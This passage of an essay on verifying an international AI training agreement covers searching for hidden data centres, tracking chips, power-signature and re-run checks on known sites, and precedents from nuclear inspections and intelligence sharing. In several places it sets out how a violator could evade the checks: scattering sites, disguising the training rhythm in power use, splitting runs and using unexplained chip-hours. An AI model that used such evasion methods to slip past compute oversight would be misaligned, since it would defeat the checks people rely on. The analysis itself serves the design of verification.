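Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* looked at sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and still judged ordinary satellite photographs "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch", because many big data centres look too much like other industrial buildings. It found the photographs much more useful for monitoring sites already located.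 In April 2025, for example, the company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but a photograph from earlier that month showed that part of the foundations was still missing.

This seems to contradict Koopmanschap and Barten, but the two studies considered different kinds of search. The Federation of American Scientists looked at what an analyst could do with public or commercial images. Clouds can obscure these, and recent high-resolution ones are expensive, starting at about $15 per square kilometre. At that price, covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost about $144 million, and most of the pictures would show mountains, desert and farmland. A government with its own satellites doesn't pay by the square kilometre, and an inspectorate could save money by looking only near power lines and substations.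 The Federation also suggests trying thermal cameras. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can measure heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

Epoch AI's own searches suggest how the two views fit together, because satellite images worked well once the analysts knew roughly where to look. Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres, and it usually learns of a new one from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases. After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts, who knew that some were in Madison County, searched satellite images of the county and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also come across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for one of Meta's. An inspectorate looking for a secret site would have no announcement or news article to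 start from, and would probably need a tip from an informant or an intelligence service.

Outsiders sometimes find secret installations. In 2021, American researchers used pictures from the satellite company Planet to reveal more than a hundred missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* takes this as a sign that governments have lost their monopoly on such information. That is encouraging for an inspectorate that can buy the same pictures. But a missile field in open desert is much easier to recognise than one windowless building on an industrial estate. American intelligence may also have known about the silos already and kept quiet.

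False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose a country has 200,000 buildings of roughly the right size and ten of them are hidden data centres. If software wrongly flags one in every 500 ordinary buildings, it will flag about 400 of them. Inspecting those 400 at the rate New START allowed, 18 a year, would take about 22 years.

Electricity records could shorten that list, since a data centre draws power steadily day and night and most buildings don't. However, aluminium smelters, paper mills and cold stores also draw steady power, as do cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has 137 known mines with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. The inspectorate would also need access to the records, which usually belong to a utility in the suspected country. A site that generates its own electricity may not appear in them.

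### What a hidden site could train

Whether it matters that small data centres are hard to find depends on what someone could do with one. On the earlier assumption that an H100 achieves 40% of 10^15 operations a second, 10,000 chips do 4 × 10^18, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 250,000 seconds,

or just under three days. The same chips would need about 290 days for 10^26 FLOP.

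| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What shows outside | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plant | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
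| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large industrial site | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

These times may be overestimates. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. An H100 can do nearly 2 × 10^15 operations a second with them, so a developer who kept the chips equally busy would finish in about half the time.

Whether inspectors can find violators therefore depends largely on where an agreement sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that name a limit on training. Two would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP. A violator with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years for such a run. Finishing within a year at a single site would take about 80,000 H100s. That site would draw roughly 80 megawatts and would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible, to hide. A third proposal sets the limit at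 10^25 FLOP.

The strictest proposal would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 chips can complete in a month in a building with the same cooling equipment as a hospital. It would also monitor any group of chips at least as powerful as 16 H100s, which together use about as much electricity as two electric showers. Satellites won't find groups that small, so enforcing the monitoring rule would depend on tracking the chips themselves or on people who know where they are.

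Limits are also likely to fall over time, because an agreement has to keep up with better algorithms. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that the search for hidden sites will fail before the other parts of an agreement. Smaller data centres are much harder to find, although inspectors who are already inside one can monitor each chip regardless of how many there are.

They are less certain about deliberate concealment. They think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they don't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. A site in the middle of that range could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in two months. They describe the evidence on concealment as thin. Intelligence agencies probably know the most about it but don't publish what they can find.

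### Underwater and scattered sites

An underwater data centre would have no cooling towers to photograph, because the sea would carry away its heat, so the most useful clue would be missing. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule of 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. It worked well, although the company has since ended the project. The capsule drew about 240 kilowatts, so a 10-megawatt site would need about forty of them.

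Training a model in an underwater data centre would be strange and expensive. Large training runs have frequent hardware failures, and nobody can replace a failed chip without raising the capsule. The capsules need electricity and data cables from the shore, and satellites can see the ships that carry them out and lower them. An underwater site might therefore be hard to spot once it is running but fairly easy to notice during construction, if someone is watching that coast. Putting chips underwater also makes no difference to a count of chips.

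Spreading the computing over many small sites is the more serious difficulty, because each site can look like an ordinary business. But it slows the developer's training, since the sites have to exchange results over long distances, and it requires extra staff and equipment at each site.

But every extra site is another one that somebody might find. Suppose inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding 100,000 chips in one place. If the violator spreads the same chips over 100 sites, the inspectors have the same 90% chance of finding at least one of them if they can find each site with a probability of only 2.3%. (The chance of missing all 100 is then 0.977^100, or about 10%.)

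This calculation overstates the inspectors' chances because it assumes that their chances of missing each site are independent. A violator would probably build all the sites to the same design, so a method that overlooks one will overlook the rest. Inspectors who did find a site would see 1,000 chips in a modest server room, which may be legal by itself, and they would still have to show that it was working with 99 others. A human source inside the project might be able to name all the sites, which makes scattered training one of the cases where intelligence services have the greatest advantage over inspectors.

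### Several searches at once

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining independent methods, and they describe satellite images and electricity records as independent. A building that looks ordinary may have a suspicious electricity bill, or the reverse. This is a fair point for large sites but not for small ones, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. A site that draws too little power to stand out in electricity records therefore also needs too little cooling to stand out in a satellite image.

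In a hypothetical case with 100 hidden data centres, satellites alone would find 60, electricity records 50, and informants 30. If the three methods were independent, satellites and electricity records together would find 80, and informants would find six of the remaining 20, for a total of 86.

Now suppose that 30 of the 100 sites are too small or too well hidden for either satellites or electricity records. Each method still finds as many sites as before, but all of them are among the other 70. Together they find about 67, and informants bring the total to 77. But a government that understands this weakness will make all of its secret sites too small or too well hidden for either method. Satellites and electricity records would then find nothing, and the inspectorate would have only the 30% that informants can find.

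Other kinds of sensor are little help in searching for undeclared data centres. Instruments that detect vibrations or noise from cooling machinery have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion or check for underground activity, but they can't be used to search a whole country. Monitoring internet traffic would reveal little about a training run at a single site, because most of the data passes between chips inside the building.

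Building permits, sales records, job advertisements and staff gossip have different weaknesses from satellites, so they can reveal sites that satellites miss. Smaller sites leave fewer of these traces because they employ fewer people and buy less equipment. An inspectorate could collect the public information itself and run a programme for whistleblowers. But it would still rely on intelligence services for information from agents and intercepted messages, and those services would choose what to share.

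### Would tracking new chips end the search?

Another approach, which Scher and Thiergart also favour, is to track the chips instead of looking for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new AI chip went straight from the factory to a monitored data centre, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only once, when a country joins the agreement, because no new chips could reach a hidden site after that.

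This may be feasible in principle. TSMC and ASML are bottlenecks in chip production, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could secretly build a factory for such chips today, and that governments could halt production at any factory that refused to be monitored. That last step would be hard to carry out. China, for example, would have to let foreigners monitor the output of the factories it hopes will replace Nvidia's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, not such political obstacles.

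The chips already sold are the larger problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten use a later Epoch AI figure of 20.2 million "chips", probably also measured in H100-equivalents. Of these, 15.7 million belong to companies that Epoch AI could identify, about 1.1 million to Chinese owners as a group, and 3.4 million to everyone else. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

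Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would identify many of the remaining owners and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden data centre. The limit offers little comfort, because a million H100-equivalents would nearly match Colossus 2, the largest data centre by computing capacity that Epoch AI knows of, and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days. The missing chips are probably scattered among thousands of ordinary owners, but the count alone is not enough to establish that.

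Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership but not location, and its estimates for China leave out smuggled chips, the ones inspectors would most like to find. The newsletter ChinaTalk argues in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing capacity unless sellers have to identify their customers. If that is right, an intelligence service would also have trouble getting the information inspectors lack.

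Counts of locations are less complete than counts of owners, but they are improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that covered 13 American sites at its launch in November 2025. A year later it had 96 sites in several countries. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier figure, that Epoch AI had located 15% of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI now estimates that its database covers 45% of the AI computing capacity in use, but the share could be anywhere from 30% to 78% because nobody knows the world total precisely.

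Most of the capacity missing from Epoch AI's data is surely not secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, mainly those that began operating in 2024 or later, and has looked hardest at the United States. An inspectorate with declarations from every government would start with a much more complete count, but it would need to account for nearly all capacity before the remainder stopped mattering. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and inspectors can account for 99% of them, the other 200,000 are enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in two weeks.

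Hidden chips could become more dangerous over time even as some wear out, because developers would probably keep finding better ways to train models. If a tenth of the chips failed every year, 59% would still work after five years. If the FLOP needed for a given capability also halved every year, the surviving chips could do about 19 times as much useful training as the whole stock could at the start (0.59 × 32). Both rates are assumptions, but at that failure rate the stock would become less dangerous only if algorithms improved by less than about 11% a year. An agreement might slow that improvement by restricting research, though secret research would be even harder for inspectors to detect than hidden chips.

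New chips could also escape tracking. If factories shipped 10 million H100-equivalents a year and 1% disappeared on the way, somebody could collect 100,000 in a year. Inspectors would still have to find those chips, though tracking would at least show that they were missing, which is more than inspectors know about many of the chips sold so far.

Chip tracking would therefore shrink the search each year it worked, but it wouldn't end it. The search would be hardest at the start, when the inspectorate was new and each government had had time before signing to decide which chips to leave out of its declaration. The inspectorate could check a declaration against sales records, but rival governments' estimates of what chips the country already had would probably be the best evidence of what was missing.

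## Checking what a known data centre is used for

After finding a data centre, inspectors still have to work out what its chips are computing. No international inspector has tried this, though American and Russian inspectors spent decades on a similar problem. Satellites could count missile launchers, but inspectors had to visit a base to see how many warheads each missile carried.

### What inspectors learned that satellites could not

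New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines, but they cannot see how many warheads a missile carries under its nose cone. Each side therefore declared its totals twice a year and accepted up to ten inspections a year at its missile and submarine bases. The host told the inspectors how many warheads were on every deployed missile at the base, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads.

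Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but the host did not know which ones the inspectors would choose. If a tenth of a country's missiles carried more warheads than declared, ten random choices would have about a 65% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9^10). The US government thought the risk of detection could discourage false declarations.

In 2020 an American government report still found the United States and Russia in full compliance with New START, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time. The two governments suspended inspections that year because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia would stop exchanging data but keep to the treaty's limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

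Without inspectors, American intelligence still gave the State Department high confidence that Russia had done nothing large-scale above the New START limits in 2024, according to the department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). The department could not determine whether Russia had stayed within 1,550 warheads all year, because Russia had been close to that number when it last shared data and might have gone slightly over for part of the year. The department added that inspections and fresh data would have been "uniquely valuable", though they would not have removed all the uncertainty.

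Even when it had inspectors under New START, the United States also relied on satellites and other national technical means. While the treaty was in force, the government had to certify to the Senate every year that these were sufficient to monitor Russian compliance, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't*.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the main limits for another year, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said he knew of no such agreement (Antiwar.com, *State Department Official*). In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported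 that the two countries were not holding talks on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned that Russia could quickly load more warheads onto its missiles if the United States began expanding its deployed arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Satellites would be poorly suited to detecting this because the number of launchers would stay the same.

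The INF Treaty dealt with another thing that satellites could not see, which was whether a factory was still making a banned missile. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the permitted SS-25, which had a similar first stage. Americans who lived beside the factory could check what left it without going inside. They could measure any departing vehicle large enough to hold an SS-20, X-ray part of the missile it carried, and look inside a handful of missile canisters each year.

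Inspectors could monitor the gate of a data centre and record every server that went in or out. This would track chips but not finished models, which are much easier to move. Inspectors therefore have to check the computing while it happens or reconstruct it from records afterwards.

### An AI inspection, step by step

Scher and Thiergart describe most of the steps such an inspection would need, though no inspectorate has tried them together.

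Inspectors would first count and identify the chips, since an operator might list powerful chips as weaker ones. They could ignore most ordinary processors and gaming graphics cards, as American export rules do. They also wouldn't have to open every server. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers, and the operator has misdescribed 1% of the servers. Inspectors who open 300 servers at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was misdescribed (1 − 0.99^300).

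The operator would also give the inspectors a register of what each chip did and when. The inspectors would compare it with their own measurements, starting with electricity. A power meter would expose a crude lie, such as a register that lists chips as idle while they are drawing full power. Smaller amounts of hidden work are harder to exclude. At a 100-megawatt site, a 5% error in estimating the power needed for the declared work leaves 5 megawatts unexplained. That is enough to run about 3,600 H100s, which could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in 81 days.

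In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham derived an upper limit on the hidden computing that a given power record allows. They have since described the limit as weak against an operator who is trying to cheat. It becomes much tighter if inspectors can re-run the declared work, presumably because the inspectors then know more accurately how much power that work needs.

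Network measurements can rule out some kinds of cheating more firmly. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging gradients, the corrections to the model's weights calculated from each batch of data. Chips that answer written questions only need to send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A model with a trillion weights has about two terabytes of gradients. Exchanging them once over a connection of one megabyte a second would take 23 days, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges.

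A group of 128 H100s could still train a model by itself, but it would need about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP. It could reach a lower limit of 10^24 FLOP in 226 days. Scher and Thiergart consider limiting communication between groups one of the most effective methods available if governments needed verification soon, because it uses existing equipment and doesn't require inspectors to read code. It would interfere with permitted services that send images or video, and it would become less effective if developers learned to train with much less communication.

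Inspectors could then re-run samples of the declared work. A developer normally saves copies of a model during training. Inspectors would randomly choose some of the intervals between copies, repeat that training in a neutral data centre, and check whether the results matched the saved copies. If the developer had divided the run into 1,000 intervals and falsified 5% of them, re-running 60 would expose the fraud about 95% of the time and require 6% of the original computation.

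The neutral computers would have to handle the developer's code and weights, which Scher and Thiergart think a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Both sides would also have to trust the building. Counting operations leaves a loophole, because chips often repeat calculations during honest training to save memory. The count has to allow for these repeats, and an operator might use some of that allowance for undeclared work.

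The last step is to account for all the chip time. In a 30-day month, 20,000 chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours. Suppose re-running confirms what the chips were doing for 60% of that time, slow connections rule out a large training run for another 30%, and the chips were switched off for 5%. The remaining 720,000 chip-hours would allow about 10^24 FLOP at the rate assumed earlier, or a tenth of a 10^25 limit. The operator therefore appears to have stayed within the limit that month. But the unexplained time from ten such months, or from ten such sites in one month, would be enough to reach the limit, so the inspectorate has to total it across sites and over time.

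Inspectors could avoid much of this work if the operator let them read all the code that its chips run. That needs no new technology, but few governments would agree to it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud providers' billing records and rough power monitoring are ready now, but tamper-resistant counters inside chips would need between 18 months and four years of development, and another four years to become common enough. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature.

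### How training looks to a power sensor

A sensor on a data centre's power supply could help show whether the centre is being used for training or inference (running a finished model to answer requests), because the two use electricity in different patterns. It would reveal much less about a developer's secrets than reading the developer's code would.

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange gradients. This happens about once a second, and power drops by roughly 30% during the pause. Inference has no shared rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and the mix of work keeps changing. Each chip in a training run also draws less power at the end of each step, when it updates the model's weights, because it is mostly waiting for its memory. This second drop doesn't occur during inference, which doesn't update the weights.

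In April 2026 Ansari found no published study that gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Three studies later that year provided some of the missing numbers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the readings of a meter serving a whole data centre. The other two were laboratory tests in which researchers clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) taught software to recognise training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) taught software to recognise the permitted work and flag everything else.

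| Study | Type of test | Training detected, no hiding | Training detected, with hiding | False alarms | Cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulation of a data centre, with some costs measured on one A100 chip | At least 96% of five-minute periods | As few as 27% of five-minute periods; at least 87% of runs within a day | 1% of five-minute periods; 3 in 2,000 simulated days | 93% to 267% more computing for the two hardest cases |
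| Gargiulo and Kulp | Laboratory, one H200, 1,610 recordings of five seconds | 94–100% | At least 99% for three methods of hiding; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 97% overall accuracy on work without hiding | Training 28% to 69% slower |
| Kimpson | Laboratory, one H200, 23.4 hours of recordings | At least 99.9% of five-second periods | At least 99.9% of five-second periods; all 188 hidden episodes in a day's recordings | One in 8.8 hours of permitted work | – |

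The simulated meter is attractive because a single instrument could cover a whole site. It needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate falls to 33%. Ordinary electricity meters record consumption about every 15 minutes, so an intelligence service that stole a utility's records would not find the rhythm in them. Inspectors could get suitable readings by installing their own meter.

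A false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute period would produce nearly three false alarms a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the readings and raised an alarm only when enough evidence had built up. Across 1,000 compliant data centres, the rate they measured would produce one or two false alarms a day in total. The number may be higher in practice, because other regular loads can resemble training. The electronics that control a chip's power produce their own regular pattern, and some kinds of permitted inference may too.

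The results also depend on how realistic the simulation is. The training part follows published measurements, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with readings from a real data centre. The 87% detection rate is an average over simulated runs, some much harder to detect than others, so it would be lower if a violator could make its run one of the hard ones. Nearly all the runs that escaped detection on the first day would have kept escaping this test however long it continued. Some data centres may also install equipment to smooth their power use to help the electricity grid, and inspectors would then have to place their meters closer to the chips.

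A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes 10,000 H100s 29 days. The slowdowns that Gargiulo and Kulp measured would stretch it to between 40 and 94 days. With 93% more computing it would take 56 days, and with 267% more it would take 106. These results are better than Scher and Thiergart feared in 2024, when they worried that a violator might disguise training by making it only 20% slower. But Kimpson and colleagues measured the extra computing on a very small model, and nobody knows whether the largest models would need as much. A government that badly wanted a forbidden model might also accept a run that took twice as long.

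The two laboratory studies used real chips but tested them one at a time. Software that had learned to recognise training in one set of recordings did not always work on another. Kimpson tried two versions of the software that Gargiulo and Kulp published. One always mislabelled the reading of users' prompts, which was permitted, as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

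Kimpson's own approach avoids this problem by starting from the declaration. Inspectors record the chip while it does each kind of permitted work, and later look for anything that differs from those recordings. In tests, the software usually detected hidden training about three seconds after it began, even though it had been given no examples of training.

The system's reliability then depends on the reference recording. When one kind of permitted work was missing from it, the system raised alarms almost the whole time the chip did that work, so inspectors would at least know that something was wrong. When the operator had trained a model during the recording, the system could miss hidden training without raising any alarms on permitted work. In one faulty set-up it missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised as few alarms on permitted work as the working version did. Kimpson concludes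 that inspectors should witness the recording and regularly test the system with training they arrange themselves. They would also need recordings from several days, because the system flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days when its reference came from a single session.

The false-alarm figure offers limited reassurance because the chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours. The system monitored it doing permitted inference for only 28 minutes and raised no alarm, but that is too short a test to rule out a true rate of six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every eight hours or so would mean about 1,200 an hour at a site with 10,000 chips. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on any of them, and Kimpson did not test that.

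An alarm from this system also means only that the chip did something its operator had not declared. The system responded the same way to training, ordinary scientific calculations and a training run that discarded everything it learned. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which gives inspectors a reason to ask questions but may have an innocent explanation.

### What a site visit may miss

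A sensor that recognises the rhythm of training can show inspectors that a data centre is training a model, but not how much training it has done. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and a developer declares 9 × 10^24. If inspectors can measure the total only to within 20%, the true figure could be as high as 1.08 × 10^25, which is over the limit. The United States had a similar problem in 2024, when the number of Russian warheads was so close to its limit that a small error mattered.

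A developer can also stop a training run below the computing limit and continue training the same model later, perhaps at another site. An agreement could count both runs towards one total, but inspectors would have to recognise the model in the second run. Ansari points out that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for how much computing they use. None has an independent technical way to check those figures, or to detect developers who avoid a limit by splitting up a run or training a new model on an older model's answers.

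A model's purpose is even harder to establish. A model trained to write software may also be good at finding security holes, and inspectors cannot tell the two purposes apart with a power sensor because the training is the same. Inspectors who could examine the training data might notice something suspicious, such as a large collection of radar images. They would learn less from the data of a general-purpose model, whose owner may not have decided how to use the model. To find out how people use the finished model, a person or a program would have to read their requests.

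Research on better training methods may not need a large data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide to develop around half of the new techniques in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s fit in one server and draw about as much electricity as a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips of that size.

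This kind of research gets harder to hide as it progresses. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Scher proposes that inspectors review the training code at monitored data centres for unreported techniques. This could stop a violator from using the results on most of the world's largest computers, though it would not uncover the original research. If both sides trusted an automated reviewer, it could read the code and report only whether the code broke the rules.

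The review is one of 28 methods that Scher lists, and several of the others, such as interviewing researchers, depend on people. Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the most capable systems. 100 interviewers, each holding two interviews a day for 200 days a year, could see 20,000 people twice a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee an interview to prevent misconduct, though its presence could also discourage the researcher from talking.

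Inspectors could also work permanently inside the leading AI companies, as regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. A reporting scheme could pay employees for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who reports a secret government project takes greater risks, so Scher would also consider asylum for the whistleblower's family. Signed statements from employees that no forbidden research is taking place would be cheap, but a competent violator could easily get them. Lie detectors might add a little information, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

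Most of these methods work best at organisations inspectors already know about. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be most effective for secret projects, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI systems take over most of the research.

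## Giving inspectors secret intelligence

A government that learns of a secret AI project from a spy or an intercepted message may want inspectors to confirm that the project exists, so that other countries will believe it. But passing a tip to inspectors can expose the person who supplied it, and a government can also use tips to send inspectors wherever it wants.

### From a tip to a visit

Suppose an informant in country B photographs a delivery list showing that 5,000 AI chips went to a warehouse that B has not declared. If only four people in B have seen the list, giving inspectors a copy would nearly identify the informant. The informant's handlers in country A will therefore probably sanitise the tip by removing whatever shows where it came from. The inspectors might receive only an address and the words "possible AI hardware".

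This protects the informant but gives the inspectors very little basis for judging the intelligence. They don't know whether the source was a person, a satellite or a rumour, or whether several reports all go back to the same person. They also see only what A's service chose to send. Suppose the service has ten independent reports about the warehouse, each with a 70% chance of being right. Three point to a violation and seven to an ordinary business. If the inspectors began by thinking a violation was as likely as not, they would put the probability at about 3% after reading all ten. If the service forged nothing but sent only the three incriminating reports, they would put it at about 93%.

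The inspectorate then compares the tip with its own information. It might check whether B's chip register is 5,000 short, or buy a satellite image of the warehouse. If it is still suspicious, it asks B for an explanation and then for access. B now knows which building is under suspicion, so it can refuse entry or move the chips, and it may be able to work out who talked. The informant can also be exposed by a leak from the inspectorate's office before the visit, by the inspectors walking straight to one locked room, or by their report.

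### Evidence that inspectors can check

In North Korea in 1992, inspectors found the first evidence themselves. The country had declared less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of it from reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, which should have matched but did not. The analysis suggested several operations. In a briefing to the UN Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), the agency's head, Hans Blix, compared the plutonium and waste to two gloves from different pairs. There had to be more of both somewhere, but inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the missing plutonium came to grams or kilograms. In an oral history from PNNL, an American laboratory, an IAEA veteran recalls that the North Koreans had not realised how much the agency's technical skills had improved because of Iraq.

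A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the waste was easier to look for. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two likely waste stores, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997). Agency officials had visited one of them in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building with military equipment inside. Images taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which was now hidden under earth. At the other site, newer images showed the North Koreans covering the store with soil, removing the road and planting trees. The officials also visited a third site that September and ruled it out.

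The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that North Korea refused further access, saying that the sites were military and objecting that the agency was using information from a third party. The IAEA team replied that its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites. That reply would have been much weaker if the American images had been the only evidence.

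Blix formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, about seven months after the first discrepancies appeared. The agency's Board of Governors looked at the images in a closed session and backed him without a vote. In March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accused agency officials of joining an enemy's plot. The Security Council voted 13 to 0, with two abstentions, to "invite" North Korea to comply. The combined evidence had convinced the board, but it did not get the inspectors into the waste stores, and a 1994 deal between the United States and North Korea postponed any inspection of the two sites by at least five years. Fischer considers the images a useful precedent for giving the IAEA access to national intelligence, but he also calls the special inspection procedure "very confrontational".

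The dispute over Iran's alleged weapons studies began with documents that the United States showed IAEA officials from 2005. The documents reportedly came from an Iranian laptop and described work on a uranium compound known as green salt, tests of high explosives, and changes to a missile that might have let it carry a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries but conceded that some details were accurate. In 2008 the IAEA reported that it had much of the material only in electronic form and was not allowed to give Iran copies.

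Iran had a reasonable complaint about this, whether or not it was lying, because an accused government cannot properly test a document it is not allowed to keep. But a guilty government also has a strong reason to demand the originals, because they could help it find whoever leaked them. The countries that supplied the material had to weigh the safety of their sources against giving Iran a fair chance to reply.

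The IAEA tried to settle the matter by looking for agreement among separate sources. By 2011 it had information from more than ten countries and from its own work, and it judged this information credible overall. In 2015, about ten years after the first documents appeared, it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued until 2009. Inspectors can be much quicker when they have the documents themselves. In 2003 the IAEA exposed documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger as forgeries, largely by checking names and dates.

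A leaked training log or a conversation between AI engineers would be more like the Iranian documents than the North Korean waste. Anyone who knows the field well could fake one, and AI systems probably make that easier. A list of chip serial numbers would be better evidence, because inspectors could compare it with factory records and then look for the chips.

### When intelligence flows the other way

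The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) began work in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. It relied on governments for intelligence, and UN resolutions called on them to help, as the Arms Control Association noted. Iraq was hiding weapons material from the inspectors, so they tried to eavesdrop on the people hiding it.

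In 1996 and 1997, UNSCOM inspectors carried commercial radio equipment around Iraq and recorded the coded communications of Saddam Hussein's security forces. Couriers then took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States, according to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999). UNSCOM therefore depended on other governments to tell it what the recordings contained. The United States gave the parts about forbidden weapons to Richard Butler, who ran UNSCOM, and his American deputy, and kept the rest. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that officials described the intelligence the United States received as a by-product of the inspectors' work, and blamed Iraq for using the same organisations to guard its weapons and its president.

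UNSCOM's leaders knew about the radio scanners. In March 1999 Gellman reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence had also eavesdropped through the inspectors' remote camera system. It had done this without UNSCOM's knowledge, to gather information that had nothing to do with forbidden weapons, according to the account in the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing about it. A White House spokesman would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been in the dark, but he said that everything the United States did was to support it, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

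Saddam had claimed for years that the inspectors were working for the CIA, and Time observed that the disclosures strengthened his protests. Iraq had already shut the inspectors out after American and British bombing in December 1998, so the disclosures did not end the inspections, but UNSCOM never went back. Its successor put inspectors on the UN's own payroll instead of borrowing them from governments. Blix, who led it, wanted inspectors to receive intelligence but not supply it.

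Under a one-way rule, the intelligence service never hears what the inspectors found, so it can't easily tell whether its informant is reliable. The rule would also be hard to keep in AI inspections. The same data centre may do work for a bank, an army and a secret police force, so inspectors looking for a forbidden training run could learn a lot about all three.

### A draft agreement for AI

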